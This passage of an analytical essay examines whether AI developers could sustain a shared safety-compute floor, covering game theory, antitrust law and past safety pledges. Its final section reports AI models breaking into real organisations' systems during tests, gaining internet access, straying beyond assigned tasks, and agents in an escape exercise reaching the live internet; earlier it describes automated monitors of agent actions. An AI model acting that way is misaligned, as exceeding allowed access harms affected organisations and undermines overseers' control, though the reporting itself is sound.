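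Automated audits could help more directly, because agents leave better records than people do. An inspector may have to ask human researchers how they spent a week, whereas agents work from written instructions on identifiable chips. Anthropic already passes every action on its most-used agent platform through an automated monitor, which examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see around 50 of them. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, but similar software could label each agent's task as safety or capability work and total the chips used for each every day.

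If an audit of this kind revealed a breach within a week, the breacher would gain a lead of less than one calendar day. Even if research moved at three times today's pace, that lead would equal only about 2.5 days of today's progress. At today's pace, a breach that went undetected for three months would gain 11 days. Faster detection could therefore more than offset the effect of faster research.

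But rivals would have to trust the labels, and a developer that ran its own classifier could train it to label product work as safety work. An outside evaluator would need to run the classifier, check a sample by hand and promptly send the result to the other members. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's study to keep it from competitors, so developers may resist sharing even this result. A single weekly percentage, though, would reveal much less about their research than the evidence Anthropic withheld.

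## Would the floor hold if one developer saw a decisive advantage?

Developers usually enforce a safety floor by threatening to stop complying themselves, or to cut off the breacher, after a breach. These threats do little to deter a developer that expects a *decisive advantage*, a lead so large that rivals can no longer catch up or punish it. A developer might expect one if its next model could speed up its research enough to put it permanently out of rivals' reach.

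### When winning ends the rivalry

In the quarterly game with a discount factor of 0.873, complying forever is worth 23.6 to a developer. An ordinary breach is worth 18.7, or 4.9 less. Now suppose that a breach also creates a chance of winning outright and a chance of a disaster that leaves the developer with nothing. If nobody wins outright or causes a disaster while everyone complies, breaching pays when

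Δp × (W − V) > Δd × V + (1 − Δp − Δd) × C.

Here Δp is the rise in the developer's chance of winning, W is the prize, V is the value of complying (23.6), Δd is the added chance of disaster, and C is the net value of lost cooperation (4.9). The developer loses C only if the rivalry continues. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and replaces all the developer's later earnings.

| Rise in chance of winning | Added chance of disaster | Expected gain from winning | Expected loss from disaster | Expected loss of cooperation | Better choice |
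|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 7.6 | 4.7 | 3.4 | Comply |
| 30% | 20% | 22.9 | 4.7 | 2.4 | Breach |

If the developer has a 10% chance of winning, the danger and the threat of punishment both matter. If the added chance of disaster were 10% instead of 20%, the developer would breach the agreement.

A developer with a 30% chance of winning the prize of 100 would breach the agreement even if failing to win meant losing everything, because that chance alone is worth 30 and complying is worth 23.6. No later punishment can deter a developer once its chance of winning times the prize exceeds the value of complying, which happens here at about 24%.

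The calculation includes only the loss of the developer's own business as the harm from a disaster. If the developer also valued the harm to everyone else at 100, the 20% risk would add 20 to its expected loss, and it would comply even with a 30% chance of winning.

### Breaching before the moment arrives

If developers know in which quarter the decisive opportunity will come, backward induction may lead them to breach long before it does.

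An uncertain date weakens the floor much less, because it only lowers the discount factor. If the opportunity has a 10% chance of arriving in any quarter, the discount factor falls from 0.873 to 0.786, still above the threshold of 0.667, so the floor holds until the opportunity comes. But this assumes that a breach today doesn't affect who gets the opportunity. If the opportunity goes to whoever is ahead, developers have another reason to breach early.

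Doubt about whether anyone can win also helps the floor hold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), an unreviewed preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing is rational over a wider range of conditions when the winner's advantage is smaller or when it is less certain what success requires. The pressure to race is greatest when the two states are almost level. In some cases the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the other uses the pause to try to overtake it.

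### How much does the first breacher gain?

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) analyse a similar choice for two rival states. They consider agreements that rely on AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has been doing or block forbidden work.

In their model, a state gets 1 if both keep to the agreement. If one breaches, both race. The winner gets U, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if the race ends in disaster. The agreement is stable if

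U × (1 − d) × p < 1,

where d is the chance of disaster and p is the first breacher's chance of winning if there is no disaster. With a prize of 1.5 and a 10% chance of disaster, the agreement holds as long as p is below 74%. If the prize is 2, the limit falls to 56%, though a one-in-three chance of disaster would raise it to 75%. The inequality also implies that no head start makes a breach worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/U, which is one third for a prize of 1.5. (The paper gives this cutoff as 1/U, or two thirds, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

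An agreement is therefore most stable when breaching it first adds least to a state's chance of winning. If evenly matched states detect a breach quickly, that chance stays close to 50%.

Chips that block forbidden work prevent most breaches, but a state that found a flaw in them could race while its rival was still blocked. Chips that only report violations leave the rival free to respond, so the first state to break the agreement gains less. However, both states then have a lot of unrestricted compute ready for a sudden and more dangerous race.

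A state that is already ahead may refuse to join on equal terms. With the same prize of 1.5 and 10% chance of disaster, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.08 from racing and 1 from an equal deal, so its rival would have to offer it at least 8% more.

A prize of 1.5 suits states that care mainly about keeping what they have. Aarne and Petrie estimate that the prize would be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra resources in proportion to their amount, which is probably closer to how profit-seeking companies value them. In the quarterly example, the prize of 100 is 4.2 times the value of complying. With a 10% chance of disaster, the agreement would fail if the first breacher had more than a 26% chance of winning, so even instant detection would not be enough to sustain it. In the model, losing is also as bad as catastrophe, but a company might survive as a runner-up, which makes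 racing more attractive.

### Deploying at a loss

Suppose that in Tan's model of a winner-takes-all race, deploying AGI costs 10, it has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cause each developer a loss of 100. His formulas then give three thresholds.

| Value of a safe AGI | What changes above it |
|---|---|
| 12.5 | Each developer would rather deploy first than let its rival do so |
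| 37.5 | The first to deploy expects a profit |
| 62.5 | The two developers together expect a profit |

If a safe AGI is worth 25, a developer expects to lose 10 by deploying first and 20 if its rival deploys first, so it deploys. Tan calls the range of AGI values where this happens, from 12.5 to 37.5, the "suicide region". If a disaster caused a loss of 200, the region would extend from 12.5 to 62.5. Kapelko points out that when the winner takes everything, the region exists however small the expected damage is.

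A developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's is even quicker to deploy. If it thinks the rival's AGI has only a 75% chance of being safe, its threshold for deploying falls from 12.5 to 6.25. The threshold falls further as the cost of a disaster rises, and at a cost of 200 the developer would deploy an AGI of almost no value just to keep its rival from deploying first.

Inspections can help or harm safety, depending on when they happen. Early in the race, they can show a developer that its rival is far from deploying, so it can spend more time on safety. Near the end, they may show a trailing developer that it is about to lose, and it may deploy an unsafe system before its rival does.

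Much of this depends on Tan's assumption that second place is worth almost nothing. If the loser kept half the value, neither developer would have any reason to deploy first at a loss.

### Is a decisive advantage realistic?

Most of the debate about decisive advantages concerns whether one state could use AI to dominate the others. *Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to doubt this. Progress may be continuous, in which case a developer would need to be many steps ahead instead of one. Catching up is often cheaper than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its model on the leader's outputs. Rivals can also steal models. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, too low to stop a determined state. An explosion of AI-driven research might create a larger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose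 control of its own systems.

Other researchers disagree about how far AI could upset the military balance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts worry AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, while James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts. Two of its three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers are not independent.

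A company needs much less than military dominance to escape punishment by its competitors. It might be enough for the competitors' customers and investors to desert them. But recent leads have been short. Epoch AI estimates them at roughly three months over open-weight models and seven months over Chinese models. Leads of that length don't look decisive unless automated research makes a few months matter much more.

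Governments might also step in before a company could use its lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that the US government already buys AI for military use from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and may develop closer ties to AI companies. If a developer expected its government to take half the prize, breaching with a 30% chance of winning would be worth 24.4, barely more than the 23.6 from complying. Patell and Guest also think that foreign adversaries who feared a decisive US advantage might consider preventive war, even though such an advantage may be technically impossible.

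A safety floor can fail even if no developer has a decisive advantage, because developers act on what they believe. A developer that wrongly expects to win will breach the floor, and a rival that believes it is about to lose may do the same.

### Removing the temptation

If the winner must share its gains, developers have less reason to rush. In the example based on Tan's model, giving the loser 40% of the value raises the threshold for deploying first from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two developers jointly. Companies could arrange such sharing through a *windfall clause*, a promise made in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI.

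The main objection is that nobody may be able to make the winner pay. Tan's remedies need an authority with power over every developer, and Kapelko points out that none exists worldwide. Patell and Guest describe two related problems with promises between states. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that has become far more powerful, and its leaders' intentions may change once domination is within reach. Developers could reduce these problems by exchanging shares in one another before the race is decided, so that payment would not depend on the winner's choice, but the shares would be worth little if the winner could ignore the courts.

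In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that comes close to building AGI first, provided the project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A leading developer that believed this promise could spend longer on safety without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it.

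However, OpenAI would have to keep the promise when it had the most to lose by doing so. It would also judge for itself whether the rival qualified, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise also helps a single project win, so it replaces the danger of a close race with the danger of an unchecked winner. OpenAI no longer mentions stepping aside in its April 2026 statement of principles, according to Euronews (2026). Altman wrote instead that the technology should be shared broadly so that nobody holds decisive power.

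**Sabotage.** Punishment can still deter a developer that expects to win if it comes before the developer has won. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will disable threatening AI projects rather than wait for a rival to dominate them. They expect states to begin by spying and covertly corrupting training runs, then openly attack power or cooling systems, and bomb data centres as a last resort. This threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would deter anyone from trying for a monopoly. To keep it stable, they recommend clear steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

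The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* adds that attacks on data centres wouldn't stop improvements in algorithms, which may eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so deterrence would only buy time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that deterrence also depends on a delicate level of security, with projects secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals but exposed enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage.

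Companies can't lawfully sabotage one another, but developers that adopt a safety floor could agree in advance to let an outside body halt a suspicious training run. Suppose a breach would otherwise give a developer a 30% chance of winning. If the outside body stopped two out of three breaches in time, that chance would fall to 10%. If the added chance of disaster stayed at 20%, the developer would do slightly better by complying.

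## Does antitrust law allow developers to agree on a safety floor?

In the United States, competitors can break the law by making an agreement, even if none of them keeps it. No court has ruled on a safety floor between AI developers. Older cases suggest that a floor on safety effort is more likely to be legal than a joint pause, but the terms that would make either agreement hold also increase the legal risk.

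### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Taken literally, that would cover many ordinary contracts, so courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. Under the *per se rule*, they condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking why the companies made them or what harm they did. Under the *rule of reason*, they study the market and weigh the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

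Agreements to limit output usually fall under the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court instead applied the rule of reason to a college sports association's limit on televised football games, because colleges can't run a league without agreeing on some rules. The association still lost because its limit kept prices up and reduced the number of games on television.

Safety is a weak defence under either rule. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Courts can consider whether an agreement helps competition, but not whether competition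 is too dangerous for an industry. This is a problem for AI developers because the main argument for a safety floor is that competition makes each of them put too little effort into safety.

Developers would do better to argue that a floor improves competition. A verified minimum might give customers the confidence to buy a model they can't inspect. In 1999 the Supreme Court similarly accepted that a dental association's limits on advertising might help competition, because patients struggle to judge dentists' claims. But this argument covers only benefits to customers, and a court that follows the engineers' case may ignore how avoiding a catastrophe would benefit everyone else. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient when the risks are catastrophic, but a developer's lawyers can't rely on that.

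### Why a floor is safer than a pause

An agreement to pause developing or releasing products is very close to a limit on output. Under a safety floor, each developer still decides what to build, when to release it and what to charge. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would see a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to "jointly invest in safety research while independently determining our development timelines".

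A high enough floor could still look like a limit on output. Suppose a developer with 100,000 research chips would have used 8,000 for safety without an agreement, leaving 92,000 for capabilities. Under a 20% floor, it would need 115,000 chips in total to keep 92,000 on capabilities. Under a 60% floor, it would need 230,000. If nobody can buy that many chips, customers could argue that the developers had in effect agreed to slow down.

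The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection for joint research. According to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), the act guarantees that courts will judge covered ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. It also excludes most terms that restrict or require a member's research outside the joint venture. The act would therefore probably cover a safety laboratory that five developers fund together, but not a promise about how each uses its own chips. Developers could include a contribution to such a laboratory in the floor. The contribution would also be easier to check than chip use, but a shared laboratory could not replace each developer's tests of its own models.

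### The more binding the deal, the greater the risk

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who then pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares the antitrust risk of several versions of this scheme. The last column of the table below applies the same designs to a safety floor.

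| Version | Antitrust risk of a pause | Equivalent safety floor |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Each announces its own 20% target |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one developer's failed test stops another's work | Each hires the same auditor to check its 20% |
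| All sign a pausing agreement | High, because a court may apply the per se rule | All sign a 20% agreement |

The shared auditor suits a floor better than a pause, because if one developer fails to reach 20%, the others can carry on as before. But separate contracts don't guarantee protection from a lawsuit, because courts can treat them as a single agreement if each developer signed on the understanding that its competitors would too.

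Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection make a pause effective but also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The same is true of a floor. A developer can lawfully match its rivals' safety spending, so developers could sustain a floor without any agreement if that spending were visible. A developer could also announce that it will spend 20% on safety as long as its rivals do, but a plaintiff might describe that announcement as an offer.

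### When a floor becomes a ceiling

Competitors that agree on a minimum may also agree, openly or tacitly, that nobody will exceed it. In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association over smog controls. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to share patents on these controls without royalties, which looked like a public service. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to install new devices, or compete for publicity about them, until every company was ready.

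California wanted exhaust controls on new cars. In an antitrust suit, the federal government alleged that carmakers had agreed to tell the state they could not fit the controls before the 1967 model year. After California approved devices from other manufacturers, the carmakers fitted controls to their 1966 models. They settled the suit in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to restrain work on pollution controls, so the allegations never went to trial.

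The European Commission's 2021 case against German carmakers was similar, and the companies admitted their involvement. Engineers from BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, even though the companies had not fixed prices. It did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as a standard AdBlue filler neck.

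Suppose five AI developers of equal size spend 35%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 5% of their research compute on safety, an average of 18%. A 15% floor raises the average to 21% if the top two don't change their spending. If everyone settles at 15%, the average falls to 15%, so the agreement reduces safety.

The top two developers might cut back on safety without any secret deal. Before the agreement, they could win cautious customers by doing more than their rivals. Once every developer can advertise that it meets the industry standard, the extra spending may win fewer customers. A floor should therefore let members exceed it and advertise that they do, and an evaluator should report which members exceed it as well as which fall short. Members should not agree on release dates or require everyone to use the same safety methods.

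### The European exemption

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must:

- improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress;
- give consumers a fair share of the benefit;
- contain no restrictions that it doesn't need;
- leave substantial competition in the market.

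An agreement among washing machine makers is a useful precedent for a safety floor. In the late 1990s, companies that made most of the machines sold in Europe agreed to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient models. The European Commission exempted the agreement in 1999. It estimated that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills, and that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost. The companies still competed on price and could make their machines more efficient than the agreement required.

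European law is more willing than American law to count benefits to people other than the buyers. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines generally require the people who benefit to overlap substantially with the product's consumers, which may be true of AI products that much of the public uses. The guidelines also favour sustainability standards that are open to any company and leave members free to do more. However, the guidelines were not written for AI safety, and developers would have to prove that their floor reduces danger, which is harder than measuring a washing machine's electricity use. A floor allowed in Europe could still be illegal in the United States.

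### The lawsuit against the developers

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that this would reduce the value of their subscriptions. The plaintiffs want an injunction and treble damages (three times the customers' loss) on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide.

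According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The proposal was Amodei's September essay, which said the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

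The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety, but they object to competitors arranging the slowdown among themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

The plaintiffs may struggle to show what the companies agreed to. Amodei's essay set no common speed, and rivals can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it. Any company may also slow down on its own, and competitors may jointly ask the government for new rules. Lehane's statement is better evidence of contact between the companies, but he was talking about safety work, which may not have limited any company's development.

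Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that a judge refused in November to separate SpaceXAI from the other companies. The judge did not decide in that ruling whether the companies had broken the law.

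### The Banks–Schiff bill

In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would exempt some AI safety cooperation from antitrust law (U.S. Senate, 2026). Companies could share information and help each other with serious AI risks, including weapons, model theft and loss of control. They could also agree to delay or limit AI development or release if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how.

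Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost exclusively to reduce those risks. They would not need the department's approval, but the department could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall. That could help if the agreed minimum had in practice become a maximum. But the notices would be secret, so customers and smaller rivals might not know that an agreement existed.

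The bill doesn't clearly cover a safety floor. A promise to spend 20% of research compute on safety is more than an exchange of information or assistance, but it isn't obviously a delay or limit on AI either. To qualify, developers might have to argue that the floor limits capability development. If they then failed to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose, their claim that the floor limits development would become the other side's best argument. Congress could avoid this by adding minimum safety commitments to the list of protected agreements.

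Supporters include Google and the advocacy group Encode AI, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Senator Adam Schiff's office, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

### Is an exemption necessary?

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that developers need a law because guidance from federal agencies can't stop customers or states from suing. Official reviews of proposed agreements can also take months. Its authors are not neutral, since their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the bill's sponsors on it. But their argument has a relevant precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust law should not block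 companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed an explicit exemption the next year.

They also have some evidence that the law discourages cooperation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter foreign companies that train models on the outputs of American models. Agreeing on a share of research compute would be a bigger step than that discussion. But companies may also use antitrust law as an excuse to avoid cooperation they don't want.

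Officials have been sceptical of an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new competitors. Mondaq also quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate safety cooperation is already legal. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also opposes an exemption, and its summary calls the industry's request "a ruse".

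Developers have taken different positions on whether they need an exemption to cooperate. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Three weeks later, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. These positions are compatible if the law allows ordinary safety work but not a joint slowdown.

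Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another worried that if agencies accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, companies would soon ask them to accept other social goals. The Chamber had asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so the experts might object less to a safety floor.

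The agencies may issue new guidance on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024 and have since asked the public about replacing them. The research organisation RAND and several other groups urged the agencies to cover AI security in any replacement. Developers with a draft floor could ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement.

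Guidance would help a floor more than a pause, because developers can already reasonably argue that courts should judge a floor under the rule of reason. The remaining risk would come mostly from private lawsuits. Congress could remove most of that risk by making the floor mandatory, since companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring, as Felstead notes about a mandatory pause.

### How legal risk weakens the floor

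**Contracts.** Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, and in the European Union an agreement that breaks Article 101 is automatically void. A developer that breached the floor could therefore try to recover its deposit by arguing that the agreement was illegal. If this argument had a 50% chance of succeeding, the deposit needed to deter a breach in the earlier example would double from 2.3 to 4.6. Some other penalties are also legally risky. Excluding a member from shared research might look like a boycott, and agreeing in advance to punish a breach with a price war would itself be price-fixing.

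The agencies' 2014 statement covered sharing technical details of cyber threats, not companies' output, costs or plans. How much research compute a developer has and how it divides that compute are much closer to a business plan. An auditor could collect these figures and tell members only whether each developer had met the floor.

Until 2023, American agencies offered some protection for surveys of competitors if a third party ran them, the data were at least three months old and nobody could identify one company's figures. These conditions would have suited a safety floor badly. With a discount factor of 0.873, the floor can survive a delay of two quarters before rivals respond to a breach, and the three-month rule would use up one of them. Combined figures could also hide a breach. If four equal developers spend 22% and a fifth spends 12%, the average is still 20%.

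Suppose that in each quarter of compliance, there is some chance that a court ends the agreement and awards damages. Each developer would pay 2 in ordinary damages, or 6 if damages are trebled, which is two quarters' earnings under the floor. A developer that breaches is not liable for that quarter. The table shows the discount factor needed to sustain the floor.

| Chance of losing in court each quarter | Injunction only | Ordinary damages | Treble damages |
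|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2% | 0.680 | 0.694 | 0.721 |
| 5% | 0.702 | 0.737 | 0.807 |
| 10% | 0.741 | 0.815 | 0.963 |

At a discount factor of 0.873, developers keep to the floor under treble damages only if the chance of losing an antitrust suit is below about 7% a quarter. With ordinary damages, the limit is about 13%. Extending the research joint venture act's limit on damages to safety floors could therefore make these agreements considerably more stable, even without a full exemption. Legal risk also gives a developer a respectable excuse to leave the agreement. If it says its lawyers advised it to stop complying, its rivals can't easily tell whether that is the real reason.

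In Europe and the United States, leniency programmes can spare the first member to report a secret cartel from punishment. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by reporting the AdBlue cartel. In the United States, a company that qualifies for leniency and helps the plaintiffs can also avoid treble damages, which in the example would cut its bill from 6 to 2. Members of a legally doubtful floor would therefore have reason to report it first. But an openly published floor leaves little to report, and the American programme covers crimes such as price-fixing. Leniency would be a greater threat to members that secretly promised one another not to exceed the floor.

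## How have AI developers kept the safety promises they have made?

By December 2026, no group of frontier developers had publicly agreed to a binding minimum of safety compute, staff or time. The closest examples are promises by single companies, lists of good practices that several companies signed at a government's request, and pauses in training. Few of these specified an amount of safety effort, and none gave rivals a way to enforce a company's commitment.

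### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", according to the announcement quoted in Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024).

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune (2024) then reported, citing half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never kept the promise. They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total never came close to the promised 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about their account.

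Even complete records might not have shown whether OpenAI kept its promise. One source told Fortune that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% of its compute in each of the four years or 5% a year. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023, the team could expect 20,000 at a time under the first reading and 5,000 under the second. Under the second, OpenAI might still have been on schedule if the team used far less than 20% in its first year. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, so if its stock later quadrupled, 20,000 chips would be 5% of the total.

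OpenAI's shortfall in safety compute became public after more than ten months, through leaks that followed resignations. In the quarterly game, that delay is long enough for a developer to gain from a breach. But OpenAI's rivals had promised nothing in return, so they had no agreement to abandon. The episode is good evidence that a vague promise of safety compute can go unkept when nobody can check it, but weaker evidence of how a company would behave if a breach would end its rivals' cooperation.

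### Promises to governments

The White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies later that July, and nine more signed afterwards. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights and share information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company's public conduct against a detailed rubric. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, each scored at least 60%.

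The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, but companies have good reason to keep those details secret. OpenAI ranked first even though it had reportedly failed to deliver the 20% it promised, a promise that was not among the commitments scored. The researchers blame the design of the scheme, which was often vaguely worded and included no way to monitor what companies did. Two years later, public information still left it highly uncertain how far the companies had complied.

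In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Just before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published a progress report that cited its Preparedness Framework. It had published that framework in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, so the promise to have one required little new work, just as OPEC's easy quotas required little of its members.

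Twelve companies eventually published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded them against 65 criteria and gave scores of 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies specified the capabilities that would make them pause development. A company could therefore meet the Seoul deadline without committing to stop at any particular point.

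### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone, which limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

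The clause would be a mild form of retaliation if it were applied to a safety floor. If a rival cut its safety share from 20% to 10%, OpenAI might drop to 12%, so the rival would keep part of its advantage. But if every developer followed the same clause, none could start a downward spiral, because each could cut only after another had gone lower. A spiral would have to begin with a developer that had no such clause, or one that wrongly accused its rival of carelessness.

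Anthropic changed its position more sharply in February 2026, when it dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

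Anthropic was in effect describing the lone complier in the payoff table. Its new condition also fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can add only as much safety as its lead allows. But in a close race, when the pressure to cut safety is greatest, Anthropic would have no significant lead, and the policy would commit it to the least.

Anthropic has also offered to slow down if other leading developers verifiably do the same. The offer doesn't require Anthropic to do anything until someone accepts it. No rival had publicly accepted it by December 2026, so Anthropic's willingness to keep its side remained untested.

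### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless held back some of their work that year.

| Developer and month | What it held back | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training aimed at releasing its latest models | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests |
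| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, October | Planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model had strayed beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety during the August pause. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down.

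These were real sacrifices. In the earlier example, a developer gained an 11-day lead by moving all its safety chips to capabilities for three months, and OpenAI gave up about that much time in September. The actual loss was probably somewhat smaller, since the pause did not cover all of OpenAI's research.

However, every pause in the table followed something the developer's own models had done. A company whose agents have just attacked another business has to repair its security and reassure customers and regulators, whatever its rivals do. A safety floor would require developers to give up compute even when nothing had gone wrong. The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop expensive work within days, but they are little evidence of whether it would hold back for long without an incident.

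Anthropic's later decision to postpone its next pre-training run by at least six weeks is better evidence. The delay was longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses, and Anthropic accepted it even though no public agreement required its rivals to wait.

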